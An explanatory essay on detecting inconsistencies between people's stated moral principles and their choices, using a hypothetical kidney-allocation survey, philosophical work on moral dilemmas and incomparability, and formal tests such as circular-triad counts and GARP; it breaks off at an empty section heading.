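# Finding inconsistencies in a person's moral preferences and mapping personal values from choices

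## What a mismatch between moral principles and choices can mean

The moral principles people state, their judgments about particular cases and their choices are often inconsistent with one another. Philosophers use these mismatches to test moral theories and revise their own views. Economists check whether a person's choices could all come from one ranking of the options, and psychologists study why answers shift. Computer scientists encounter the same mismatches when they try to model a person's values from their answers. A mismatch is fairly easy to detect but harder to interpret, because the same set of answers can come from two conflicting values or from reading a question too quickly.

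A hypothetical survey respondent says that hospitals should never consider a patient's past behaviour when deciding who receives a donated kidney. She then sees pairs of patients and picks one from each pair to receive a kidney. In five of the pairs, the two patients are alike in age, family and time on the waiting list, but one of them drank heavily for years. She gives the kidney to the other patient in four of those five pairs.

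Her question is still debated in medicine. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) designs the rules for allocating kidneys in the United States. Its *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy* mentions organ failure caused by a patient's own behaviour among the criteria that the network has analysed on ethical grounds. Researchers have also asked members of the public about pairs of patients much like hers.

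Respondents have their own reasons to care about what explains their answers. Paulo (2019) points out in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* that when two moral beliefs formally contradict each other, at least one is false. Paulo adds that people want to see themselves as reliable, and that others find it hard to trust someone whose moral responses they cannot predict.

The mismatch also matters to anyone who uses her answers. A survey team that reported her principle to policymakers would in effect advise them to ignore drinking, while a team that reported her choices would advise them to count it. Some researchers want to train AI systems on people's choices, so that the systems can make or assist moral decisions as those people would. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, note that this approach usually assumes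 stable preferences, and they doubt that moral preferences are stable. A system trained on the respondent's five pairs would keep passing over drinkers on her behalf, whether or not she would endorse that. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) raises a similar worry about kidney allocation, that tools built on unstable answers may depart from the values of the people who gave them.

### Principles, judgements, choices, preferences and values

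A stated principle is a general moral claim a person says they accept. A case judgement is a verdict on one situation, real or imagined. Philosophers often use "judgement" more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, for example, counts general convictions as judgements too, and treats principles as possible descriptions of the outlook that a person's judgements express. The narrower usage is more useful here because it separates what the respondent says about all patients from what she says about two of them.

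A choice is the selection of one of the available options. The respondent's choices are hypothetical and don't affect any real patient, so each is also a case judgement, because by picking a patient she gives her view of who should get the kidney.

A preference is someone's comparative evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "Agent A prefers X to Y", which distinguishes it from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y and from the claim that X is good. Choices are evidence of preferences, but most writers do not equate the two. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, but most economists have not gone that far. Under his definition, a respondent could never choose against her preferences, and a mismatch between her principles and her choices would leave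 only her statements to explain.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who developed one of the standard accounts of values, defines them in *Basic Human Values* as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Values are broader than norms and attitudes, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. For example, disapproval of heavy drinking is an attitude, while concern for the welfare of all people is a value. Each person also ranks values by importance, so two people who share every value may still decide differently if their rankings differ.

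According to Schwartz's *Understanding values*, people rarely consider their values consciously in everyday decisions, and become aware of them when an action or judgement has conflicting implications for different values they cherish. The respondent may therefore have stated her principle in good faith and only found out that she also cares about personal responsibility when she had to choose between two patients.

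### Four kinds of mismatch

Her judgements about particular cases seem logically inconsistent with her principle. If past behaviour should never affect the decision, then drinking should not decide between two patients who are otherwise alike. No single answer breaks this rule, because she had to pick somebody and might have picked at random. The evidence is the pattern across her answers, and five pairs provide only weak evidence. A fair coin would pass over the drinker in at least four of the five pairs about 19 per cent of the time (6 of 32 possible sequences).

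The mismatch may also be only apparent. Heavy drinking can count against a patient because the patient is to blame for it, or because it suggests that the patient will take poor care of the new kidney. Keswani and colleagues heard both reasons when they interviewed members of the public. If the respondent meant only that patients should not be punished for their past, and she chose as she did because she was worried about the new kidney, her choices are consistent with her principle. If she meant that the past should play no part at all, even in predicting how a patient will care for the kidney, they are not. Her answers alone cannot show which she meant, so someone has to ask her.

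Principles can also conflict with one another. Suppose the respondent accepts, besides her principle about past behaviour, that a kidney should go to the patient in whom it will last longest. She can follow both principles until she meets a patient whose drinking history actually predicts that the transplant will fail early. Philosophers who study moral dilemmas discuss whether such a conflict means she has made a mistake.

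A third kind of mismatch is between two judgements about cases, and needs no stated principle. The respondent might pass over a heavy drinker yet favour a patient who damaged his kidneys by ignoring treatment for high blood pressure. These judgements concern different people, so they do not by themselves contradict each other. Paulo distinguishes formal inconsistency, which is logical contradiction, from practical inconsistency, an idea he takes from the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar. Two responses to similar cases are practically inconsistent when they would lead to incompatible actions if the cases were one and the same. The respondent's two judgements formally contradict each other only if she also believes that the patients do not differ in any morally relevant way and that cases without such a difference deserve the same verdict. She can avoid the contradiction by denying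 the first belief, but she then has to explain what the difference is.

Campbell and Kumar's example, which Paulo retells, comes from occupied Norway. A family was sheltering Jan Baalsrud, a wounded resistance fighter, and the mother concluded that they had to surrender him because the Nazis would kill them all if they found him. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. The family could see no morally relevant difference between the two young men, and they decided to protect Baalsrud. No one in the story states a general rule. The family changed their decision because of the comparison, which would have failed if the mother had thought that Marius being her son was a relevant difference.

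Finally, a person's actions can conflict with her stated principles. The respondent might sit on a real hospital committee, repeat her principle at the start of the meeting, and then vote against every heavy drinker. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* offers an explanation of how an action, which is not a statement, can be inconsistent with one: anyone who makes a moral claim, even one aimed only at other people, is committed to a universal claim, which the speaker's own conduct can violate. Its opening case is Ted Haggard, an evangelical preacher who publicly condemned homosexual sex while secretly meeting a male masseur for sex. Psychologists use a broader notion of inconsistency. In *Moral inconsistency*, Effron and Helgason (2023) review work on people who fail to practise what they preach, people whose behaviour varies morally from one occasion to the next, and people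 who judge similar behaviour in others differently.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

If the respondent confirms that she meant her principle strictly, the mismatch is real, but it still has at least four possible explanations.

She may have a value conflict. She wants hospitals to treat patients without regard to their past, but she also thinks people bear some responsibility for what they do to their bodies, and a choice between two patients cannot fully satisfy both concerns. If she does have this conflict, we would expect her to make the same choice next month and, on reflection, to be able to defend it while still feeling that the principle matters.

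Noise is variation in a person's answers to the same question that doesn't reflect a change in their values. Perhaps she was tired, skipped a line in some descriptions or clicked without much thought, and answered against drinkers four times by chance. In that case, her tally should differ if she answers the same five pairs on another day.

A framing effect is a change in someone's answer caused by morally irrelevant wording, order or layout. The survey may have put the drinking at the top of each description, or called the patient "an alcoholic" instead of "a patient with a history of alcohol dependence". If framing explains the respondent's choices, presenting the same facts differently should reverse some of them. A version in which the patient stopped drinking ten years ago wouldn't test this, because it changes the facts and the respondent may reasonably answer differently.

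The remaining possibility is that she reasoned poorly. She may have had criminal records in mind when she stated her principle and never noticed that it covers drinking too. *Questions in Decision Theory* (Gilboa, 2010) uses a definition of rationality that can test for this. Behaviour is rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after being shown an analysis of it. The analysis must not add new facts, so a gambler who regrets a bet only because it lost has not shown any irrationality. To apply the test here, an interviewer would show the respondent her principle beside her five choices and tell her nothing more about the patients. If she then wants to change the principle or any of the choices, she made a mistake by her own standards.

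The test does not show which of her answers was the mistake. She might withdraw her choices, or she might decide that "never" was too strong and amend the principle. Reflective equilibrium, the method that John Rawls made central to moral philosophy, allows both, since it means adjusting principles and judgements to each other until they agree. Rawls also wanted to filter the judgements first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his "considered judgements" come from people who are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. This filter should remove some noise and bad reasoning, but a calm, well-informed person can still be confidently wrong.

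| Explanation | The same question comes back | The wording changes but the facts do not | Someone points out the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value conflict | Same choice | Same choice | She defends the choice and still sees the force of the principle |
| Noise | Choice varies | Choice varies, but not with the wording | She has no settled choice to defend |
| Framing effect | Same choice, if the wording is the same | Choice follows the wording | She often agrees that the wording misled her |
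| Poor reasoning | Usually the same choice | Usually the same choice | She corrects the choice or the principle |

Asking the same question again therefore separates noise from the other explanations, but does little to tell those explanations apart. A person may make the same choice every time because they hold a conviction, because the question always contains the same loaded phrase, or because they repeat an error.

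Each prediction can also fail. A real value conflict may look like noise if the respondent has no ranking of the two values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes people who cannot say which of two losses they would prefer, such as the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, because they cannot compare the two. If they have to answer, they may well answer differently on different days. Conversely, noise can look like conviction when a person remembers her earlier answer and repeats it. A changed answer can also come from reflection rather than noise. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their opinions while explaining them, as new reasons occurred to them.

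Gilboa himself describes a weakness in the test for poor reasoning. Suppose two people make the same questionable choices, and a theorist explains the problem to both. One follows the argument and wants to change her answers. The other does not understand it, keeps his answers, and so counts as rational. A respondent who keeps their answers may therefore have a considered view or may not have understood the argument, and one who changes them may only be deferring to the person asking. According to *Fallible but improvable* (2026), openly recognizing one's own inconsistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing it.

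The explanations can also combine. Gilboa holds that most people who fall for a framing effect can be convinced that they decided wrongly, which makes framing partly a matter of reasoning. Value conflict probably contributes too. If the respondent's concern for equal treatment and her belief in personal responsibility are almost equally strong, a loaded word or a passing mood may be enough to change her answer. A neutral description would then remove the framing effect but would not resolve the conflict between her values.

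## Why a conflict of values need not be a contradiction

A person whose values conflict has not necessarily contradicted herself. Philosophers have examined this issue most closely in their work on moral dilemmas. In the strict sense, someone faces a moral dilemma when she ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* retells a well-known example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student wanted to join the Free French forces to avenge his brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his mother lived with him, and he was her one consolation. He believed that he had an obligation to go and an obligation to stay.

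### How two obligations seem to produce a contradiction

The two obligations do not contradict each other as they stand. What contradicts "he ought to go" is "it is not the case that he ought to go", and a duty to his mother is not the same as the absence of a duty to fight. To derive a contradiction, one has to add two principles that many people find plausible. Under the agglomeration principle, a person who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both A and B. The other principle is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has an obligation to do the impossible. The argument then runs:

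1. The student ought to go (A).
2. The student ought to stay (B).
3. He cannot do both A and B.
4. From 1 and 2, by agglomeration, he ought to do both A and B.
5. From 3, because "ought" implies "can", it is not the case that he ought to do both A and B.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. The facts of the case establish line 3, so we have to reject agglomeration, or the principle that "ought" implies "can", or the claim that he really has both obligations.

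Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration in his essay *Ethical consistency*, first published in 1965. In his view, someone who understands the student's situation thinks that he ought to do each of the two things, but not that he ought to do both, just as he can do each but not both. Williams also thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs in what happens to the side that loses. Someone who decides that one of two conflicting beliefs is false no longer holds it, but someone who acts on one of two conflicting desires may keep the other and regret not having satisfied it.

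Giving up agglomeration altogether would block some reasonable inferences. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, borrows the example of Smith, whose country requires him either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist and ought not to fight. Intuitively, he ought to perform alternative service, but in standard logics of obligation that conclusion depends on combining his two obligations. Beirlaen therefore proposes that two obligations combine only if the person can fulfil both. This restriction allows Smith's obligations to combine but not the student's.

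Other defenders of dilemmas, including E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg, kept agglomeration and gave up the principle that "ought" implies "can". One reason to give it up is that a debtor who gambles away the money still seems to owe it. But a theory that requires the impossible doesn't give people the guidance they need when they face a dilemma.

Opponents of dilemmas deny that the student has both obligations, all things considered. Either one overrides the other, though he may not be able to tell which, or they are equally strong and he is obliged only to do one or the other. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, defends this "disjunctive" analysis for conflicts that have no solution. It fits many cases well. If two people are drowning and a bystander can reach only one, few would say that she acts wrongly by not saving the other. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013)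 similarly argues that when several people are in equal need and none has a particular claim on someone's help, failing to help one of them is not necessarily wrong. On this view, a hospital with one kidney and two equally suitable patients faces a painful decision but not a dilemma.

The analysis is harder to accept for the case in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. An obligation to save one or the other may be the best moral guidance available to her, but it does not seem to capture what she owes each child.

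Rejecting agglomeration does not entirely remove the problem, because another derivation does not use it. This one relies on two principles: no act is both obligatory and forbidden, and if doing B makes C inevitable, then anyone who ought to do B ought to do C. If the student stays with his mother, he inevitably does not go. Since he ought to stay, he ought not to go. But he also ought to go, so the same act is both obligatory and forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dilemmas describes these principles as harder to give up than the other pair. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reject the second, which has odd consequences. For example, someone can help an injured traveller only if the traveller has been injured, but a duty to help him hardly implies that he ought to be injured.

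The dispute is about which obligations exist, and neither side has to accuse the student of careless thinking. If dilemmas are impossible, he is wrong to insist that he ought, all things considered, to do each of two incompatible things. He can avoid this error by claiming only that both his country and his mother give him moral reasons to act.

### Rules that collide and rules that nobody could keep

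Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980) that a set of moral principles can produce conflicts like the student's and still be consistent. Logicians call a set of sentences consistent if they could all be true together, and Marcus defined consistency for rules in a similar way. A set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances that arise there.

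For example, Mary promises to collect one friend from the airport at five and to meet another across town at seven. The plane lands two hours late, so she cannot keep both. Her rule that people should keep their promises is still consistent, because she could keep every promise she makes in a world where planes land on time and no other accidents interfere. *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (McConnell, 1988) applies the definition to two different rules, using a case where circumstances again cause the clash, this time between a promise to meet a student and a duty to help an accident victim.

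Williams had described the opposite case, of a man who thinks that he ought not to take part in any blood sport and also that he ought to take part in foxhunting. Foxhunting is a blood sport, so he could not follow both rules in any possible world. He has to revise at least one of them, whatever situations he faces.

Some conflicts that look like the foxhunter's are actually like Mary's. In Greek legend, a goddess will keep holding up Agamemnon's expedition against Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter. It seems that he both ought and ought not to kill her, and he could not do both in any world. Williams redescribed the conflict as one between a commander's duty to further the expedition and a father's duty not to kill his child. Agamemnon could fulfil both if the goddess let the fleet sail. The kidney respondent's conflict has the same structure. "Count the drinking" and "do not count the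 drinking" are incompatible instructions, but the first comes from a belief in personal responsibility and the second from a concern for equal treatment. She would not have to choose between patients if there were enough kidneys.

However, Marcus's definition is very lenient. It counts the rules "never count heavy drinking against a patient" and "always count heavy drinking against a patient" as consistent, because people could obey both in a world where nobody drinks heavily. Anyone checking real answers needs a stricter standard, and a natural one is whether a person could follow both rules in a case where both apply. McConnell raises a related complaint. A defence lawyer who must keep her client's secrets and also be candid with the court gains nothing from learning that her duties would never clash in a world without perjury.

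*Normative Inconsistency* (Payette, 2017) describes two other standards that logicians have proposed. For Georg Henrik von Wright, a set of norms is consistent if people can follow it, so it can't require something while also permitting people not to do it. Charles Hamblin looked for quandaries, situations in which every available action breaks some norm. Some codes make quandaries impossible, while others let a person avoid them only by choosing the right course beforehand. Mary's promises are consistent by Marcus's definition, but she is in a quandary by Hamblin's, so a report that her principles are "inconsistent" means little unless it names the standard.

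### Duties that can be outweighed

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) argues that moral principles often conflict without producing contradictions. He considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. She should break it, but that doesn't show that promises don't matter or that her principle about promises was false.

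Ross called the principle a prima facie duty. An act is a prima facie duty if something about it, such as the fact that it keeps a promise, would make it an actual duty if nothing else about the act mattered morally. A person's actual duty depends on everything morally significant about the act. Ross compares this to physics, where each force on a body tends to move it in one direction, but its actual movement depends on all the forces together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five basic duties in his theory: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return services, to promote the general good and not to harm others. These duties do not start out equally strong. For example, the duty not to harm others is usually stronger than the duty to promote the general good.

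No formula determines which duty takes priority in a given case. Ross imagines that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. He thinks most people would keep the promise, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it, but he doesn't say how much larger. He compares the final judgement to judging the beauty of a poem that has some beautiful qualities and some that are not. Such a judgement is at best a probable opinion, so two careful people who accept the same duties may decide differently.

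Someone who rightly breaks a promise to meet a stronger duty still feels what Ross calls compunction, and recognizes that she should make it up to the person she let down. Williams and Marcus took such feelings as evidence that dilemmas are real. They reasoned that if guilt is appropriate whichever way the student decides, he must do wrong either way. Their opponents answer that the appropriate feeling may be regret, which does not require having done anything wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think she acted wrongly. In *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason*, Fives (2024) argues against Williams that a further step is needed to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Regret in a respondent's voice is therefore some evidence that she values what she gave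 up, but not that she chose wrongly.

On Ross's account, the kidney respondent need not have contradicted herself. If she meant that hospitals have a prima facie duty to ignore past behaviour, she can hold that a concern for personal responsibility outweighed it in four of her five pairs. But she said "never", which doesn't allow for exceptions. People often state principles more strictly than they mean them, so the milder reading may be right, but an analyst who always adopts it will not find any inconsistencies. Almost any set of choices is compatible with a principle that something unspecified can outweigh.

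### Whether a consideration always has the same weight

One way to test such principles is to estimate how much each consideration counts in one pair of cases and check whether it counts as much in others. Philosophers use a similar method when they compare two cases that differ in a single respect. James Rachels (1975) described two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels thought neither man behaved worse, and concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in euthanasia either.

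Shelly Kagan objected in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) that arguments of this kind assume a factor contributes the same amount wherever it occurs, as if an act's moral status were the sum of separate contributions. Killing might be no worse than letting die when both are done from malice, but worse in a hospital.

*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives an example, inspired by Kant, in which the same factor makes one outcome better and another worse. On this view, it is better that a virtuous person be happy than unhappy, but better that a vicious person be unhappy than happy. Suppose a happy virtuous person scores 10, an unhappy virtuous person 6, an unhappy vicious person 3 and a happy vicious person 1. Happiness then adds 4 points for the virtuous person and subtracts 2 for the vicious person. No single weight for happiness fits both cases, yet the view is coherent.

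Brown does not think Kagan's objection refutes additivity. The value of a whole can still be the sum of the values of its parts, provided the parts do not overlap, and Brown shows that almost any scoring of wholes can be reproduced this way. But the parts have to be unusual, such as "either this person is not virtuous or she is happy". A model of someone's choices can similarly give a separate weight to a combination of features. Kagan's objection still rules out assuming, without evidence, that one weight per simple feature is enough.

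One reason to keep the simpler assumption where it works is that, as *A Dilemma for Reasons Additivity* notes, it explains why people feel competing considerations pull in different directions when they deliberate. But Tucker (2022) argues in *A Holist Balance Scale* that reasons can be weighed as if on a balance even when their weights vary with context. The kidney respondent might give drinking a lot of weight when it caused the kidney failure and none when the cause was an inherited disease. Someone who extrapolated from the first kind of pair to the second would wrongly see an inconsistency.

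### Options that cannot be ranked

In the conflicts so far, either one option was better or the two were equally good. But a person may find that neither is true. The small-improvement argument is the usual way to show this. Patient A is a father of two who drank heavily for years. Patient B never drank and has no children. After thinking it over, the respondent judges that neither has the stronger claim to the kidney. She then learns that the kidney would last a month longer in A than she had thought. This improved option is A+.

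If A and B had been exactly equal, the extra month should give the father the stronger claim, since anything better than one of two equals is better than the other. Yet she still does not think that he has the stronger claim, so it seems that A and B were not equal. Since neither was better, none of the three standard relations (better, worse and equally good) holds between them.

Many philosophers describe such options as incomparable. Ruth Chang argues that they can be comparable in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". In her example, Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad artist, so the two are comparable. Chang then imagines a series of artists, each slightly better than the last, from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that one slight improvement could make an artist incomparable with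 Mozart, and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, even if neither was more creative and they were not exactly equal.

Critics have attacked both arguments. Some reply that the respondent does not know which patient has the stronger claim, and that a month is too little to overcome her uncertainty. John Broome suggests that "better than" is vague, so it is indeterminate which of the three standard relations holds. Vagueness is also a problem for Chang's series of artists, because the same kind of reasoning would prove that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains are removed one at a time. These replies matter less for interpreting a survey than for the theory of value, because on all of these views someone can think carefully about two patients and have no settled preference for either.

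A survey that forces her to pick will record a preference even when she has no settled view. Suppose she picks at random in those cases, with equal odds, and always prefers A+ to A because the two differ only in the extra month. A quarter of the time, her picks will form a cycle: B over A+, A+ over A, and A over B. She will also contradict her earlier pick half the time when the survey repeats a pair she is undecided about. This variation is noise, but none of her picks is a mistake. Allowing her to answer "neither has the stronger claim" would remove most of it.

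### Whether preferences have to be transitive

Cycles are a sign of error only if preferences should be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should also prefer X to Z. The best-known defence of this requirement is the money-pump argument. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published an early version in 1955. Suppose a hospital manager has plan Z in place, but prefers Y to Z, X to Y, and Z to X. She would pay a little to switch to Y, a little more to switch to X, and a little more to return to Z. She would end up with her original plan and less money, having agreed to every switch.

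Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that a manager who sees what is going on will stop trading. In 2000, Wlodek Rabinowicz answered with a version in which the trader keeps making offers after a refusal. Even a person who plans ahead by reasoning backwards from the last offer still ends up paying. A more basic limitation is that the argument shows only that cyclic preferences are costly in certain situations. It does not identify which of the three preferences is wrong, and a cost to the manager is not obviously evidence about which plan is morally better.

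The money-pump argument also has less force against someone who lacks a ranking. The respondent could exchange A+ for B and then B for A, and end up with something worse than she started with. But she does not prefer B to A+ or A to B, so she has no reason to pay for either exchange, and she can refuse the second because she remembers what she gave up. Defenders of the money pump object that this makes her choice depend on her history as well as her current options.

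Larry Temkin questions whether "better than" is transitive, using examples that proceed by small steps. In one, most people judge that two years of excruciating torture is better than a slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long, that the milder pain is better than a still milder one that lasts twice as long again, and so on down to a mild discomfort. If "better than" is transitive, two years of torture must be better than a mild discomfort that lasts for an extremely long life, but most people judge that the discomfort is better. Temkin argues that these judgements may all be correct, in which case "better than" is not transitive.

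He explains this by suggesting that what matters in a comparison can depend on what is being compared. Duration may be decisive between two pains of similar intensity but matter much less between torture and a nuisance. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses a related case from Derek Parfit, in which adding people to a population creates inequality because their lives, though worth living, are worse than everyone else's. Parfit calls the inequality a bad feature of the larger population but denies that it makes that population worse than the original. If a consideration can count in one comparison and not in another, a series of comparisons may not produce a single ranking.

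Defenders of transitivity have to reject at least one of the judgements. Some reject a step in the middle and hold that below a certain intensity no amount of pain is as bad as torture. The boundary could be vague, but it would still be strange for a barely noticeable difference in pain to matter so much. Others accept the conclusion. Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that enough headaches can be worse than a death.

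Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore (2006) instead attribute the judgements to a mental shortcut. When two options are very similar in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide by the other, which can produce cycles even if their underlying values are transitive. Temkin's last comparison also involves an extremely long life. If each step reduces the pain by 5 per cent and doubles its length, then after 60 steps the pain is below 5 per cent of its original intensity and lasts over two billion billion years. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a life that long, so the comparison is less trustworthy than critics of the money-pump argument might hope, although this does not show that transitivity holds.

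### What a detector of inconsistency can flag

A person or program looking for inconsistencies can be most confident about answers that conflict in every case they cover. If the respondent confirms that hospitals should never count drinking, but also says that drinking should decide between two particular patients, she has contradicted herself. A pair of rules like the foxhunter's is also contradictory, and so, by von Wright's standard, is a policy that requires doctors to ignore drinking but permits them to count it. Patients A and A+ differ only in how long the kidney would last, and she has said that longer is better, so a choice of A over A+ also deserves a flag, though she may have misread the question.

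A detector should not report an error merely because two of her principles recommend different patients, she regrets the outcome, or she gives drinking more weight in one pair than in another. It should first ask whether she meant her principles to have exceptions, and whether she sees a morally relevant difference between the pairs.

Formal tests of choices such as GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, detect cycles but don't measure how firmly a person holds each preference, so cycles need an additional check. A detector can add a small advantage to the option she rejected and repeat the question. If she switches at once, the two options were probably close to equal. If her answers keep varying whichever option has the advantage, she may have no ranking, and the cycle is not evidence of a mistake. If she sticks to every choice in the cycle, she has violated transitivity, and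 she might want to revise a choice once she sees this. But if she has followed both the money-pump argument and Temkin's examples and still stands by all of her choices, she is rational by Gilboa's definition, and the detector can report only that her choices are not transitive.

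## Testing whether moral choices could come from one ranking

If a person's choices all come from one ranking, they cannot form a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The kidney respondent's five pairs could not reveal a cycle because no patient appears in more than one pair. To test for cycles, a survey has to show her the same patients in different combinations.

### Counting cycles among pairs

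Suppose she picks one patient from each of the ten possible pairs of five patients, Ana, Ben, Cal, Dot and Eve. Each choice can be drawn as an arrow from the patient she picked to the one she passed over. A cycle is a route that follows the arrows and returns to its starting point. If she picks Ben over Cal, Cal over Eve and Eve over Ben, the three patients form a cycle, and no ranking explains all three choices unless she considers the three equally deserving.

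A cycle of three is called a circular triad. When someone has judged every pair, any longer cycle contains at least one circular triad, so it is enough to count the triads. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith showed how to do this from the number of times each patient won:

d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½ Σ aᵢ²

Here d is the number of circular triads, n is the number of patients and aᵢ is the number of wins for patient i. The formula works because any three patients who do not form a cycle include exactly one who beats both of the others. A patient with four wins beats both of the others in six groups of three, one for each pair of patients she defeated. Adding up these counts for all the patients and subtracting the sum from the total number of groups of three leaves the number of circular ones.

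Suppose the respondent picks Ana every time, Ben over Cal and Dot, Cal over Dot and Eve, Dot over Eve, and Eve over Ben. The patients then have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. The first term of the formula is 5 × 4 × 9/12 = 15. The squares of the wins add up to 26, and half of that is 13, so she has 15 − 13 = 2 circular triads, where the maximum for five patients is 5. One runs through Ben, Cal and Eve, and the other through Ben, Dot and Eve.

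Two cycles out of a possible five is close to what guessing would produce. The three pairs in any group of three patients can be answered in eight ways, two of which are circular. Someone who flipped a coin for every pair would therefore produce an average of 2.5 cycles across the ten groups of three, and would produce two or fewer about 47 per cent of the time. But both of the respondent's cycles include her choice of Eve over Ben. If she had picked Ben, her answers would fit the ranking Ana, Ben, Cal, Dot, Eve perfectly. The count alone is not enough to tell whether she has a clear ranking and clicked on the wrong patient once, or guessed throughout.

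Adding patients makes guessing easier to rule out. With five patients, coin flips produce a perfect ranking about 12 per cent of the time. With seven patients and 21 pairs, they do so about once in 400 attempts.

### The generalized axiom of revealed preference

Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical, since 20 patients make 190 pairs. Many moral choices are also about how much of one thing to give up for another. Economists developed a test for such choices while studying shoppers, who face different budgets and prices from one trip to the next.

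The test relies on what a shopper turned down. If she buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. If B would have left her with money to spare, she reveals that she likes A more, because she could have had B and something extra. If she chooses A over B on one trip and B over C on another, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as C, even if she never had both available at once.

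*Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) defines the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) as follows: if a chain of choices shows that a shopper likes basket A at least as much as basket B, she must never have bought B when she could have afforded A with money to spare. Older versions of the axiom didn't allow for indifference, but under GARP a shopper who likes two baskets equally can buy one today and the other tomorrow.

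If the shopper always prefers more to less, a violation of GARP shows that no single ranking produced her choices. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that when there are no violations, some ranking of all the baskets, including those she never bought, fits her choices. More precisely, when each budget is a straight line, as it is when prices are fixed, a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced it. A utility function gives each basket a number, with higher numbers for the baskets the shopper prefers. "Well-behaved" means that the function has no jumps, that it rises when she gets more, and that a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either. Hal Varian turned the theorem into a practical test in 1982.

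Afriat's theorem concerns what could have produced the choices. Many different functions usually fit the same data, and the shopper may not have used any of them.

### A contradiction in the war dilemma

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, applied the test to a dilemma about war. Country A is certain to defeat country B but has to decide how. If it fights only on the battlefield, millions of soldiers will die, about half from each side. If it also bombs B's cities, it will kill civilians, but B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. Participants are told to imagine that they belong to neither country and to choose the combination of deaths that feels morally right.

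The budget here consists of lives. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers are at risk and every civilian killed saves about 1.5 of them, so killing 4 million civilians saves all the soldiers. Rounded to the nearest million, the options are:

| Civilians killed | Soldiers killed | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 million | 4 million | 0 |
| 1 million | 5 million | 3 million | 1 million |
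| 2 million | 3 million | 2 million | 3 million |
| 3 million | 2 million | 1 million | 4 million |
| 4 million | 0 | 0 | 6 million |

In another scenario, 7 million soldiers are at risk and every civilian killed saves 3.5 of them. Country A can kill no civilians and save no soldiers, kill 1 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers, or kill 2 million civilians and save all 7 million soldiers.

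Suppose a participant sacrifices all 4 million civilians in the scenario with 6 million soldiers, but spares all 2 million civilians in the scenario with 7 million. Her choices contradict each other:

1. With 6 million soldiers at risk, she could have spared 2 million civilians and saved 3 million soldiers. She preferred to spare no civilians and save 6 million soldiers.
2. Sparing 2 million civilians and saving 3 million soldiers is better than sparing 2 million civilians and saving no soldiers. She therefore ranks "no civilians, 6 million soldiers" above "2 million civilians, no soldiers".
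3. With 7 million soldiers at risk, she chose to spare 2 million civilians and save no soldiers, although she could have spared no civilians and saved 7 million soldiers.
4. Saving 7 million soldiers is better than saving 6 million. She therefore ranks "2 million civilians, no soldiers" above "no civilians, 6 million soldiers".

No single ranking can satisfy both lines 2 and 4. She never had to choose directly between the two outcomes, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares the two scenarios. It remains whether one counts survivors or deaths. She was willing to kill 4 million civilians to save 6 million soldiers, but not to kill 2 million civilians to save 7 million soldiers.

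The argument needs one moral assumption, that saving more people in one group is better if nobody in the other group loses. Without such an assumption, every set of choices would pass the test, because a participant might be indifferent between all the outcomes and choose arbitrarily.

### How serious a violation is

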